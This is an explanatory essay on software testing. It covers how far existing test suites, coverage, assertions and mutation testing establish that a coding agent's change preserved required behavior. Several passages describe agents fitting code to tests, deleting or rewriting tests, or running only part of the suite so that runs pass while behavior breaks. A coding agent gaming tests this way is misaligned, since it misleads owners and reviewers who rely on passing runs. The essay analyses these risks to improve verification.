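# How far an existing test suite specifies the behavior a coding agent must preserve

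## What passing the existing tests does and does not establish

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a code repository and runs commands, including tests, with little human intervention. Much of this work is on existing programs, many of which have automated tests. A common instruction is to add a feature or tidy some code while keeping the tests passing. This instruction describes the change directly but covers the behavior to preserve only through the tests, so the existing tests serve as the specification for that behavior.

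Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, describe a coding agent as a large language model (an AI model that generates text and code) connected to external tools in a loop. The model takes an action, such as editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. Much of what it reads is test results. Chen and colleagues distinguish two sources of tests: the suite that people wrote before the agent started work, which reflects what the developers intended, and the tests that the agent writes as it works. The software developer Simon Willison, in *First run the tests*, recommends starting every session on an existing project with a version of that prompt. The agent then has to find the existing suite and work out how to run it, and will almost certainly run it again later to check that it hasn't broken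 anything.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add express delivery and "keep the tests green" (many test tools print a passing result in green). The agent finds the function that computes the standard delivery fee:

```
fee(total, member):
    if total >= 50: return 0
    if member: return 2
    return 5
```

Totals are whole numbers. Orders of 50 or more ship free, and below 50, members pay 2 for shipping and everyone else pays 5. The agent edits the code around this function, runs the tests, reads any failures, revises, and stops when all the tests pass.

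A test runs part of the program on a chosen input, and its assertion compares what the program did with what the test's author expected. The shop has three tests for the fee. Test 1 asserts that `fee(80, no)` is 0, and test 2 asserts that `fee(20, no)` is 5. Test 3 calls `fee(20, yes)` but asserts only that the result is at least 0, a check a programmer might add after a bug produced a negative charge. These tests are the function's regression test suite, the existing tests that developers run after each change to detect behavior that used to work and no longer does.

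In testing research, an oracle is whatever determines whether an observed behavior is correct. In the shop's suite, the assertions are the oracle. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) mentions other forms, such as a comparison with the output of a reference implementation. A test that only prints a value has no oracle until somebody reads the output, and many tests that agents write for themselves are like this. When Chen and colleagues ran six models from late 2025 on 500 issues from open-source Python projects, the agents' tests printed values much more often than they asserted anything. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of the 500 tasks while writing new tests in only 3. The existing suite therefore provides most of the checks on behavior that must be preserved.

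### The suite as a filter on programs

A test suite accepts any version of a program that passes every test and rejects the rest. The versions it accepts are called the accepted programs. Suppose the agent, while adding express delivery, moves the fees into a table of rates and mistypes one of them. If every test still passes, the version with the wrong rate is an accepted program.

| Test | Assertion | Original | Non-members pay 6 | Members pay 3 |
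|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `fee(80, no)` is 0 | 0, pass | 0, pass | 0, pass |
| 2 | `fee(20, no)` is 5 | 5, pass | 6, fail | 5, pass |
| 3 | `fee(20, yes)` is at least 0 | 2, pass | 2, pass | 3, pass |

The tests fail on the version in which non-members pay 6, so the agent gets a chance to correct the mistake. They pass on the version in which members pay 3, even though every member with a small order now pays more than before. This is an escaped regression, a loss of behavior the shop needed that no test in the suite detects.

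There are many more such versions. One family of programs has the same form as the original, with free delivery at or above a whole-number threshold, and below it one fee for members and another for everyone else. Test 2 fixes the non-member fee at 5. The threshold can be anywhere from 21 to 80, because the tests use only the totals 20 and 80. The member fee can be any number from 0 up. If fees are whole numbers no higher than 10, the suite accepts 60 × 11 = 660 programs in this family, including the original, and no two of them behave alike.

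Preserved behavior is whatever the existing program does that the person delegating the task needs to stay the same, whether or not a test checks it. A suite under-specifies this behavior when it accepts a version that has lost some of it, and over-specifies it when it rejects a version that has kept all of it. Staats and colleagues give an example of over-specification in which a test fails because its oracle requires exactly 1⅓ and the program returns 1.3334, which is accurate enough for the application.

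They also define both faults for a single test. An oracle is sound if a pass implies that the program behaved correctly on that test, and complete if correct behavior implies a pass. Correctness here depends on the true requirements, not on whatever document tries to record them. The assertion in test 3 is complete because it passes the correct member fee, but unsound because it also passes an incorrect fee of 3. They say that people design most oracles to be complete, but that sound ones are rare in practice because an oracle often checks only part of a program's output or stored state. If they are right, an inherited suite is more likely to accept incorrect behavior than to reject correct behavior, although they offer their claim about oracles as a general observation and give no count. Even a suite whose oracles are all sound can under-specify behavior, because soundness concerns only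 the tests that somebody wrote.

The shop's requirements are partly in the owner's head and partly in its customers' habits. Relative to those requirements, the function's existing behavior falls into three groups. The tests check some of it, such as charging a non-member 5 on a total of 20. The shop also needs some behavior that no test checks, such as the member fee of 2. The rest is incidental. For example, the function charges a non-member 5 for an empty basket, with a total of 0, but if the shop never lets an empty basket reach the checkout, nobody depends on that result and the agent may change it.

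An agent can find out what the tests check by reading them. It is much harder to tell needed behavior from incidental behavior by reading the code, since the same line produces the charge on a basket of 20 and the charge on an empty one. Which behavior is needed can also change. Once an accounting script starts to call the function with a total of 0, the shop needs that answer too. Tests sometimes check incidental behavior. A fourth test asserting that `fee(0, no)` is 5 would over-specify, because it would reject a harmless version that charges nothing for an empty basket.

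### The inference from "all tests pass"

People who accept a change because the run is green are reasoning that all tests pass, and therefore nothing that had to be kept has changed. As a strict deduction this needs four premises:

1. The tests run every behavior that has to be kept.
2. They check it, so that any departure from the expected result makes a test fail.
3. They are right and current: the result they expect is the one the program is still meant to give.
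4. The whole suite ran, and nobody had altered it.

When all four conditions hold, passing the tests establishes that the agent preserved the required behavior. At least one test runs each required behavior, and that test passed in its original form. The behavior therefore matched the test's expected result, which is what the agent had to preserve.

The shop example shows why each premise is necessary. No test checks what a member pays on a total of 60, so a version that starts charging members for large orders passes. Test 3 runs the member fee code but would pass with more than one fee. If the shop decided last month that non-members should pay 6, and nobody has changed the code or the suite since, test 2 is a stale test because it still passes on a fee the shop no longer wants. If a fee of 6 is instead a mistake, the full suite would catch it, but not if the agent deletes test 2 or runs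 only test 1.

A reviewer can settle the fourth premise from the log and the list of changed files, and can ask the owner about the third. The first two are harder to settle because they concern all the behavior that must be preserved, including behavior nobody has thought about.

### The classic results on finite test sets

Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) illustrates the difficulty with a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users demand that every one be correct because they do not know in advance which ones they will need. The shop's owner does not know next month's orders either, and so needs the agent to keep the whole fee rule, which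 the tests check at only three points. Dijkstra's well-known corollary is that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

The word "never" is too strong for small cases. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that tests can try every input of a function that has a finite set of them, and that they can also show the absence of bugs for the particular inputs they test. The fee function could be tested on every input if the shop caps orders at 1,000. Two kinds of customer and totals from 0 to 1,000 make 2,002 possible calls, and a suite with an exact assertion for each would satisfy the first two premises for the returned value. Dijkstra's circuit took only two numbers as input, but already had far too many possible inputs to try them all.

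In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart showed that passing a test can prove a program has no errors, provided the criterion used to choose the test is reliable and valid. A criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough, such as "run every line". Zhu, Hall and May restate the two conditions in their survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies it would reveal the error. Suppose a program passes one test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would pass every other test set that satisfies it. Validity means that any error would make at least one of those sets fail, so the program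 has no errors.

The proof is sound, but using it requires knowing that a criterion is reliable. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough. In the shop, two suites might both run every line of a version that wrongly charges for orders of exactly 50, but a suite that tries a total of 80 instead of 50 would pass without catching the error.

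Zhu and colleagues report two later findings that ended the search for an ideal criterion. The first is that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid. The second is that, for any given program, every criterion is at least one of the two. Suppose a program has a single error. If no test set that satisfies the criterion exposes the error, the verdicts all agree and the criterion is reliable. If some satisfying set does expose it, the criterion is valid. Having one of the two properties therefore doesn't distinguish a good criterion from a bad one, and nobody can tell which property a criterion has without already knowing about the error.

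Budd and Angluin (1982) studied an ideal standard for test sets and a more modest one, both of which Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) define in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. A test set is ideal for a program if agreeing with a correct program on every test input guarantees that the program agrees with it on every input. The modest standard is relative to a fixed set of alternative programs. A test set is adequate if, for each alternative *q* that behaves differently from the program *p*, it contains some input *x* with *p(x)* ≠ *q(x)*. If the alternatives include a correct program and *p* passes an adequate test set, then *p* is correct. Otherwise, adequacy establishes only that the tests distinguish *p* from the alternatives that behave differently.

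Bergadano and Gunetti also compare testing with learning from examples. A test suite amounts to a finite list of examples of what a program does. Asking whether the list determines the program is much like asking whether a learner could recover the program from it. Both answers depend on which programs are candidates.

For a delegated change, the alternatives that matter are the versions an agent might hand back. The shop's tests are adequate relative to the versions with a non-member fee of 4 or 6. By Budd and Angluin's definition, the three inputs are also adequate relative to the version with a member fee of 3, because on the input of test 3 the original returns 2 and the changed version returns 3. The suite still accepts the changed version, because the assertion in test 3 passes for both outputs. Budd and Angluin's definition is about inputs and assumes that the outputs are compared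 in full. Staats and colleagues similarly criticize much of the early theory for assuming an oracle without examining it. Well-chosen inputs can therefore satisfy the first premise without establishing the second.

### A pass as evidence

Testing is still useful. Jeffries, replying to a critic of Extreme Programming (a development method that relies heavily on automated tests), called Dijkstra's saying "formally correct, and completely misleading". He argued that no technique gives certainty, including formal proof and inspection, but that each can reduce errors to whatever level one is willing to pay for. That is a fair answer from a team that can keep adding tests, but an owner who hands an agent an inherited suite gets only the checking that earlier programmers happened to do, often without knowing how much that is.

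When the first two premises hold only in part, a pass is evidence that a change preserved the required behavior. The evidence is stronger the more likely the suite is to fail a change that loses some of that behavior. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents produce 100 changes and 20 of them lose behavior they should have preserved. If the suite fails 16 of those 20 and passes everything else, 84 changes pass and 4 of them are bad. That is just under 5%, compared with 20% before testing.

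Suppose the agents now read the failures and rework the 16 rejected changes until the tests pass. In 8 cases the agent finds what it broke and repairs it. In the other 8 it makes an edit that satisfies the failing test but leaves the behavior broken on inputs that no test covers. All 100 changes now pass, and 12 of them are bad. The suite has not changed, but the share of passing changes that are bad has more than doubled.

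How much a pass establishes therefore depends on a fifth premise, that the change was not fitted to the tests. In the extreme case, an agent could replace the fee function with one that returns 0 when the total is exactly 80 and 5 otherwise. All three tests would pass, but almost every customer who had free delivery would lose it. An owner can learn about the function from three samples only if whoever wrote it was trying to compute a delivery fee.

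Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) allowed for this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*. They described testers as looking for a finite set of data such that any program that is "not pathological" and gives the intended result on all of the data also gives the intended result on every other input. The "not pathological" condition rules out programs like the one that recognizes 80. Later work on mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests detect them, relies on a related assumption, that competent programmers write programs close to correct ones. Zhu and colleagues, who had human programmers in mind, call that a very strong assumption whose validity is not self-evident.

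A coding agent can fit its code to the tests to varying degrees without intending to cheat. If it reads test results as it works, it learns from each failure what would make that test pass. When it then makes a failing test pass, it may have fixed the faulty behavior or only the value the test checks, and the test result is the same in both cases.

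## Coverage gaps: behavior that tests never run or never check

The first premise of the inference is that the tests run every behavior that must be preserved. Developers usually estimate how far this holds from coverage, the share of code elements of a given kind that the tests execute. A coverage tool measures this share by recording which elements execute while the suite runs.

### Lines, branches and paths

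Line coverage counts lines of code. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so each `if` has two branches, one for true and one for false. Path coverage counts routes through a function from start to end. The body of the shop's fee function has three lines, four branches and three paths.

| Tests run | Lines | Branches | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2, `fee(20, no)` | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
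| Tests 1 and 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| All three tests | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

Test 2 reaches 100% line coverage by itself because both conditions are false for a non-member with a small order, so the test evaluates both, and each condition shares a line with its `return`. If the programmer had put those two `return` statements on separate lines, the same test would cover 3 of 5 lines. Branch coverage doesn't depend on this layout.

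Path coverage is the most demanding of the three and soon becomes impractical. Ten independent `if` statements in a row have 20 branches, which two tests can cover, but 1,024 paths. A loop can make the number of paths unlimited. Projects therefore mostly report line or branch coverage.

The shop's three tests reach 100% on all three measures, yet the 660 programs counted earlier all pass them. An agent could change the limit from 50 to 60, and the tests would still pass and run the same lines, branches and paths. It could also raise the member fee, because test 3 runs that code but barely checks the result. Coverage doesn't measure assertions, so deleting all three would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

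Overall coverage can also stay high when tests miss a particular change. Suppose tests run all 1,000 lines of a program, and an agent adds 20 lines that no test runs. Overall coverage is still 98%, but coverage of the new lines is zero. Diff coverage avoids this problem by measuring only the changed lines. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage of added code lines that tests execute.

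Diff coverage by this definition misses behavior lost when a line is deleted, because a deleted line has no coverage to measure. If an agent removes `if member: return 2` from the fee function, members with small orders pay 5 instead of 2. All three tests still pass and run every remaining line, and the change adds no line for a diff-coverage report to flag.

### What 100% leaves open

The limit of 50 is an untried input. An untried state is harder to spot because the gap is in what happened before the call. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had an agent build small web-style services from written specifications and write its own tests for them. They then planted faults in reference versions of the services to see which ones the agent's tests would detect. The specification for a payment service let a client attach a key to a payment so that resending the request would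 not charge the user twice. The key had to belong to the user, but one planted fault tied it to the login session, so a user who logged in again and retried a payment would be charged a second time. Another fault tied the markers that keep a user's place in a long list of results to the login session.

The agent's tests missed both faults in all five runs, although its code handled both cases correctly. A test that pays once and retries in the same session runs the code that stores the key and the code that looks it up, but detecting the fault requires a second login between the two requests. A coverage report doesn't show that this login is missing. These faults were planted in small services, so the result shows how such a gap arises but not how common it is.

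Tests can also miss behavior that depends on configuration or platform. If the shop reads its free-delivery limit from a settings file, the tests may run the line that compares the total with the limit, but only with the default setting. A program that reads its rate files in the order the operating system lists them can behave differently on the developer's laptop and the server, even with identical coverage on both.

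Some required behavior has no code of its own. Members get free delivery on large orders only because the function checks the total before it checks membership. An agent tidying the code might swap the two lines:

```
fee(total, member):
    if member: return 2
    if total >= 50: return 0
    return 5
```

Members now pay 2 on every order, however large, but all three tests pass and line, branch and path coverage are still 100%. Full coverage can also miss a broken prohibition. For example, no line of the original program implements a rule that the shop must not write customers' addresses to a log file. An agent can break that rule by adding a logging statement while debugging, even if the tests run that statement.

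### How much of an agent's change the tests run

Dipongkor and colleagues analyzed 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) from AIDev, a dataset of agents' contributions to open-source repositories. Five agents, mainly OpenAI's Codex, produced 532 of them in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no test files, so the existing suite was the only automated test of those changes.

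The researchers measured coverage only for projects they could build and run, which left 213 merged pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python. They ran each project's whole test suite on the changed program. If the agent had changed tests, they undid those changes and ran the suite again. The difference between the two runs shows what the agent's test changes contributed to coverage.

Existing tests ran 61.5% of the added executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the added lines. A passing run on one of those pull requests shows only that adding the lines did not break the code the tests do run.

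Low coverage of new lines isn't always a gap in preserved behavior, though. When an agent writes a new feature, most of its lines do something the program did not do before, and nobody could expect an old test to run them. Refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, is closer to the case that matters here because everything has to stay the same. The breakdown by kind of change covers the 64 Java and 605 Python pull requests in which the agent changed both code and tests:

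| Kind of change | Java, existing tests | Java, with agent's tests | Python, existing tests | Python, with agent's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 39.7% | 87.0% | 18.3% | 31.3% |
| Bug fixes | 74.8% | 79.7% | 36.4% | 42.9% |
| Refactoring | no cases | no cases | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| All kinds | 70.5% | 86.1% | 24.8% | 34.5% |

Existing tests cover more of the agent's code in fixes and refactorings than in features. But even in the Python refactorings, more than half of the lines the agent wrote ran in no existing test. There were only 44 Python refactorings, so the exact figure is uncertain.

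The agents' own tests raised average diff coverage, but only 35.9% of the Java pull requests in the table and 22.5% of the Python ones gained any. Some of the Java pull requests could not gain coverage because existing tests already ran every added line. About three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain did add tests, but those tests ran other code. Error handling had the lowest coverage in both languages. Tests never ran 81.0% of the added Python lines that deal with exceptions, or 86.0% of the Java ones, although the Java figure is based on 43 lines.

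The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people's changes are better covered. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides one for Java, comparing 18,375 merged pull requests with detectable agent involvement and 95,759 without, from the same 391 repositories. The test suite ran 51.3% of the added program lines when an agent took part and 48.1% when none did, counting only pull requests that changed both code and tests in the 95 repositories the researchers could build. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 3-point disadvantage for agents to a 9-point advantage. Agents also included tests somewhat more often than people did for changes of the same size in the same repository.

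So poor coverage of new code doesn't appear to be unique to agents, at least in Java. But people who change a poorly covered file may know from experience what else depends on it. An owner who relies on "all tests pass" has chosen to do without that kind of knowledge.

### Code that runs without being checked

The second premise, that the tests check what they run, needs a different measure. In the extreme case, a test has no assertion and fails only if the program crashes or raises an exception. Milanese and colleagues found no assertion in 6.4% of the test methods that agent-supported pull requests added, compared with 10.6% of those that people added without an agent. Some of these tests may check results through helper methods, which the count missed and which people used slightly more often.

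Checked coverage, which Schuler and Zeller proposed in 2011, counts a statement as covered only if it contributed to a value that an assertion checked. A tool starts at each assertion and traces backwards through the run, collecting the statements that produced the value and the decisions that led to them. If test 3 had no assertion, the statement `return 2` would run but appear in no trace, and checked coverage would fall below 100%.

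If the test asserts that the fee is at least 0, however, `return 2` contributes to a checked value, and checked coverage is 100% again. Checked coverage detects results that no assertion checks, but a weak assertion raises it as much as an exact one.

Removing code and rerunning the tests shows more directly whether the tests check what that code does. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) illustrates this with a class that stores a number, initially 0. Its method `add` adds to the number, and `isEven` reports whether the number is even. The only test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. This test runs every method, statement and branch in the class, but it still passes if a programmer empties the body of `add`, because the number stays at 0, which is also even.

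A method is pseudo-tested if at least one test runs it but no test fails when all of its logic is removed. A tool can find such methods by deleting the body of each method in turn and running the tests. If the method has to return a value, the tool replaces the body with a fixed return value, trying, for example, 0 and then 1 for a whole number. The method is pseudo-tested if the suite passes on every version.

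Body removal and checked coverage find different weaknesses, and neither would find the problem with the member fee:

| Weakness in the tests | Branch coverage | Checked coverage | Body removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3 with its assertion deleted | full | reports `return 2` as unchecked | finds nothing, because test 2 fails |
| The `isEven` test of `add` | full | counts `add` as checked | reports `add` as pseudo-tested |
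| Test 3 as it stands, "at least 0" | full | counts `return 2` as checked | finds nothing, because test 2 fails |

In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018), Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues applied the check to 21 open-source Java projects. They excluded methods that developers rarely test deliberately, such as those that only return a stored value. Of the remaining 28,808 methods that the tests ran, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. The rate ranged from 1% to 46% between projects and was below 7% in 14 of them. The 2016 study had found rates between 6% and 53% in its own set of projects. Vera-Pérez and colleagues attribute the difference to excluding outdated methods and trying additional replacement values.

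Every project in the study had pseudo-tested methods, including one whose tests ran 97% of its lines, though that project had only two. A library for scientific images had the highest rate. Most of its pseudo-tested methods wrote descriptive data into medical image files, and the tests never checked for that data. An agent could have broken all of those methods at once without making a test fail.

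Niedermayr and colleagues use these rates to correct coverage figures. They multiply the share of methods that tests run by the share of those methods that are not pseudo-tested, and treat the product as an upper bound on how much of the project the tests can protect. In the charting library JFreeChart, the tests ran 50% of the methods, and 14% of the ones examined were pseudo-tested, so the bound is 0.50 × 0.86, or 43%. The protected share can be lower because tests that fail when a method's whole body is removed can still miss smaller errors in it. *Descartes* (2018), which describes a tool for the body-removal check, gives a real example in which at least one test failed when a method's body was removed, but none failed when the researchers changed a constant inside it.

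Methods were often pseudo-tested because of simple faults in their tests. In a library for encoding text, a test called a comparison method on a list of word pairs without checking the results. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added the missing assertion, it failed on the first pair, because the test's author had entered two words that should not match. In another library, the test for a class that copies data to two destinations asserted only that both held the same data, which is also true when both are empty.

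Some of this unchecked behavior is incidental, however. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who considered only 30 worth the effort of further testing. If developers elsewhere would judge similarly, a rate of 9% overstates how much of the behavior an agent must preserve is unchecked. But the developers in the study were deciding whether to spend their own time on tests, and an owner about to let an agent rewrite the code might judge differently.

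Nearly all of this evidence is from Java and predates coding agents. Betka and Wagner (2021), in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, ran the check on a large semiconductor industry project with more than 11,000 unit tests and found pseudo-tested methods there too. They proposed marking such code in coverage reports, so that developers could see whether any test depended on a line as well as whether a test ran it.

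### Mocks

A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of a real component, with answers that the test's author fixed in advance. Mocks make it possible to test a checkout page without charging a credit card. Suppose the shop's checkout adds the delivery fee to the order total, and its test replaces the fee function with a mock:

```
mock_fee always returns 5
assert checkout(20, no, mock_fee) is 25
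```

This test checks that the checkout adds the fee to the total, but it doesn't check the fee itself, because the test supplies the 5. If an agent changes the real fee function to return cents instead of whole currency units, a customer with an order of 20 pays 520 and the test still passes. The three fee tests would catch that change. But if the agent also updates them to expect cents, as a reasonable part of the same task, every test passes and the shop overcharges. Both functions have 100% coverage even though no test runs them together.

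A mock can also leave a test with nothing to check. Amazon's Java library for its cloud services had a method that tells a network connection which security protocols to allow. Four tests replaced the connection with a mock and put the assertion in the mock's code for receiving the list of protocols. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues emptied the method, it no longer called the mock, so the assertion never ran and all four tests passed. They moved the assertion to the end of the test, where it always runs, and the library's developers accepted the change.

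It is unclear whether agents rely on mocks more than people do. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how often new tests written by agents and by people create mocks, but the uncertainty was large.

### An agent's test for a function that does nothing

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) applies the body-removal idea to tests that agents write. Each of its 90 tasks described some behavior of a real, working program in ordinary language and asked an agent to write tests for it. To pass, the agent's tests had to succeed on the original program and then fail after the researchers replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. An AI model also judged whether the tests covered the cases that experts had listed as necessary, and whether the agent had accurately listed the tests it added.

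One task involved paperless-ngx, a document manager that can fetch documents from a mailbox. Its function `handle_mail_rule` applies a user's rule to incoming mail, for example by marking messages as read or deleting them, and returns a number. The researchers' stub replaced the whole body with `return 0`.

The agent, running GPT-5.4, chose to test what happens when the messages have already been seen. In that situation the function has nothing to do. The test asserted that the result was 0, that a counter of calls was still at 0, and that the mailbox still held two messages. The reference solution chose situations in which the function has to change something:

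| Situation tested | What the test looks at | Original function | After `return 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages already seen (agent) | result, calls, messages left | 0, 0 and 2: pass | 0, 0 and 2: pass |
| Unread messages to mark as read (reference) | calls | 2: pass | 0: fail |
| Messages to delete (reference) | messages left | 1: pass | 3: fail |

The agent's assertions are exact, unlike those in test 3 of the shop's suite. The problem is the situation tested, in which a working function and an empty one leave the mailbox in the same state. The test would fail on a version that processed old messages a second time, but it can't show that the function processes new ones.

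GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software did best on the test-writing tasks, passing on 44% of attempts. A pass required all of the checks, so the other 56% includes tests that detected the stub but missed a case on the experts' list. Raghavendra and colleagues examined the attempts in which tests had passed on the stub and repeatedly found extensive tests with weak assertions. The agents mostly tested what a function should do, and rarely what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. A later agent told to keep the tests passing would most need the tests of what should stay unchanged.

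The stub is also a very crude fault. An agent editing `handle_mail_rule` is unlikely to delete its whole body, and a test that fails on an empty function may still pass on a version that deletes the wrong message. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect smaller changes.

### Coverage and suite size

Some researchers have gone further and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of whether a suite detects faults. The study usually cited for this is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), by Inozemtseva and Holmes. According to Niedermayr and colleagues, Inozemtseva and Holmes took existing Java programs, assembled suites from randomly chosen tests, and compared each suite's coverage with its ability to detect artificial faults.

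Larger suites tend to run more code and detect more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage itself had no influence. Inozemtseva and Holmes removed this effect by comparing suites with the same number of tests, and the remaining correlation was not strong. The type of coverage they used made little difference.

Niedermayr and colleagues review earlier studies that were more favorable to coverage. One found that fault detection correlated better with coverage than with test set size. Another, on small C programs, found that both coverage and size mattered. A third, by Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong, associated higher coverage with fewer problems after release, but found that testing effort grew exponentially with coverage.

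Controlling for size is disputed. Suppose the shop had only tests 1 and 2, and a developer added one more. The call `fee(20, yes)` with an assertion that the result is 2 would complete the branch coverage and detect any wrong member fee. The call `fee(90, no)` would make the suite just as large but add no coverage and detect no error that test 1 misses among the versions considered so far. Developers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, and those tests help when they exercise something new. Holding size fixed therefore removes much of the benefit that developers get from raising coverage. Yiqun Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, argued in 2020 that size is not a confounding variable here and that experimenters should not manipulate it directly.

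This objection seems right when a developer is deciding whether covering more code is worth the work. It helps less when a developer inherits a suite and has to decide how much to trust its coverage percentage. The shop's actual third test makes the same call, `fee(20, yes)`, and completes the branch coverage just as well, but it passes on every wrong fee that isn't negative. Two suites with the same size and the same coverage report can therefore differ a great deal in what they detect.

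Neither side disputes that a test cannot detect an error in a line it never runs. When existing tests run 27% of the lines an agent wrote, the other 73% go unchecked, however good the assertions are.

High coverage is more trustworthy when it comes from unit tests, which call one small piece of code and check its result, than when it comes from system tests, which run the whole program and check only the final output. Niedermayr and colleagues found an acceptable rate of pseudo-tested methods under unit tests but not under system tests, and concluded that coverage is a valid indicator of effectiveness only for unit tests. If a few system tests ran most of a program but checked only one report at the end, the owner would see a high coverage figure but have very little protection against an agent's mistakes in anything the report leaves out.

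## Mutation testing: measuring how much behavior a suite constrains

Emptying a method's body shows whether the tests depend on that method at all. Mutation testing applies the same idea to much smaller changes. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing a 5 with a 6, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails on a mutant, the suite depends on the detail the tool changed. If every test passes, an agent could make the same change without causing a test to fail.

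DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward published the idea of mutation testing in 1978 as a way to choose better test data. It suits changes delegated to a coding agent because it covers the first two premises together. A suite detects a mutant only if some test both runs the changed code and checks the result.

### The procedure

1. Run the suite on the unchanged program and confirm that every test passes. A test that already fails can't show anything about a mutant.
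2. Generate the mutants. The tool has a fixed list of mutation operators, which are rules for changing code, and makes each mutant by applying one operator in one place. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, describe the five that Google uses. They replace an arithmetic operator, replace a logical connector such as "and", replace a comparison, insert an operator such as "not", or delete a statement.
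3. Run the tests on each mutant. One failing test is enough, so the tool can stop there and go on to the next mutant.
4. Record the mutant as killed if at least one test failed, and as surviving if they all passed.
5. Set aside the equivalent mutants. These behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test could kill them.
6. Compute the mutation score:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

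A tool can do everything except the fifth step, which often needs a person.

### Eight mutants of the delivery fee

Here are eight mutants of the shop's fee function, with the results from its three original tests:

| Mutant | Change | Tests that fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return 0` becomes `return 1` | test 1 | killed |
| 2 | `return 5` becomes `return 6` | test 2 | killed |
| 3 | `if member` becomes `if not member` | test 2 | killed |
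| 4 | `total >= 50` becomes `total < 50` | tests 1 and 2 | killed |
| 5 | `total >= 50` becomes `total > 50` | none | survives |
| 6 | `total >= 50` becomes `total >= 51` | none | survives |
| 7 | `return 2` becomes `return 3` | none | survives |
| 8 | `total >= 50` becomes `total > 49` | none | equivalent |

The three tests killed four of the eight mutants, a raw score of 50%. Mutant 8 is equivalent to the original code, because totals are whole numbers and "above 49" means the same as "at least 50". Without it the score is 4/7, or 57%. The same tests had 100% line, branch and path coverage.

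A test kills a mutant only if three conditions hold. The test has to run the changed code, which is the only condition that coverage measures. The change then has to alter the program's state, for example by producing a different value or sending the program down a different branch. That difference has to reach an assertion that rejects it.

Mutants 5 and 6 survive because the second condition fails. All three tests run the comparison, but totals of 20 and 80 give the same answer whether the limit is 50 or 51. Only a total of exactly 50 would make a difference. With mutant 7, test 3 runs the changed line and the function returns 3 instead of 2, but the assertion accepts any value of at least 0.

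A difference can also disappear before it reaches any assertion, as the changed stored number does in the earlier `isEven` test.

The fix therefore depends on which condition fails. If no test reaches the mutated code, the suite needs a test that runs it. If the mutant's state never differs from the original's, the suite needs a different input. If the difference is lost before the assertion, or the assertion accepts it, the suite needs a better assertion. For the shop, a test that `fee(50, no)` is 0 kills mutants 5 and 6, and a test that `fee(20, yes)` is 2 kills mutant 7, which raises the score to 7/7.

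The two new tests also reduce the family of 660 accepted programs counted earlier to 30, because the member fee must now be 2 and the free-delivery limit must be from 21 to 50. One of the 30 has a limit of 49. The eight mutants include one that raises the limit by one but none that lowers it by one. If the tool had generated `total >= 49`, that mutant would have survived, and a test that `fee(49, no)` is 5 would kill it. With that test, the original is the only program left in the family.

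Some wrong programs outside that family still pass, such as the earlier version with the two `if` lines swapped. None of the changes in the table reorders lines, and no test yet tries a member with a large order. A full score therefore means that the tests distinguish the original from every non-equivalent mutant the tool generated. This is Budd and Angluin's relative adequacy, except that the tests now have to detect the difference through their assertions. Whether mutation scores also predict real regressions is an empirical question.

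### Reading the survivors

For an owner about to delegate a change, the list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score. Each one is a specific change that passes the suite, and it can be restated as something a customer would notice. Mutants 5 and 6 each show that an agent could start charging for delivery on orders of exactly 50 without failing a test, and mutant 7 shows that it could raise the member fee.

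Three mutants survived, but the list has only two items because mutants 5 and 6 expose the same gap. For whole-number totals, "above 50" and "at least 51" are the same rule. The score still counts the two mutants separately. If the tool had made only one of them, the original suite would have scored 4/6 instead of 4/7 without protecting any more behavior.

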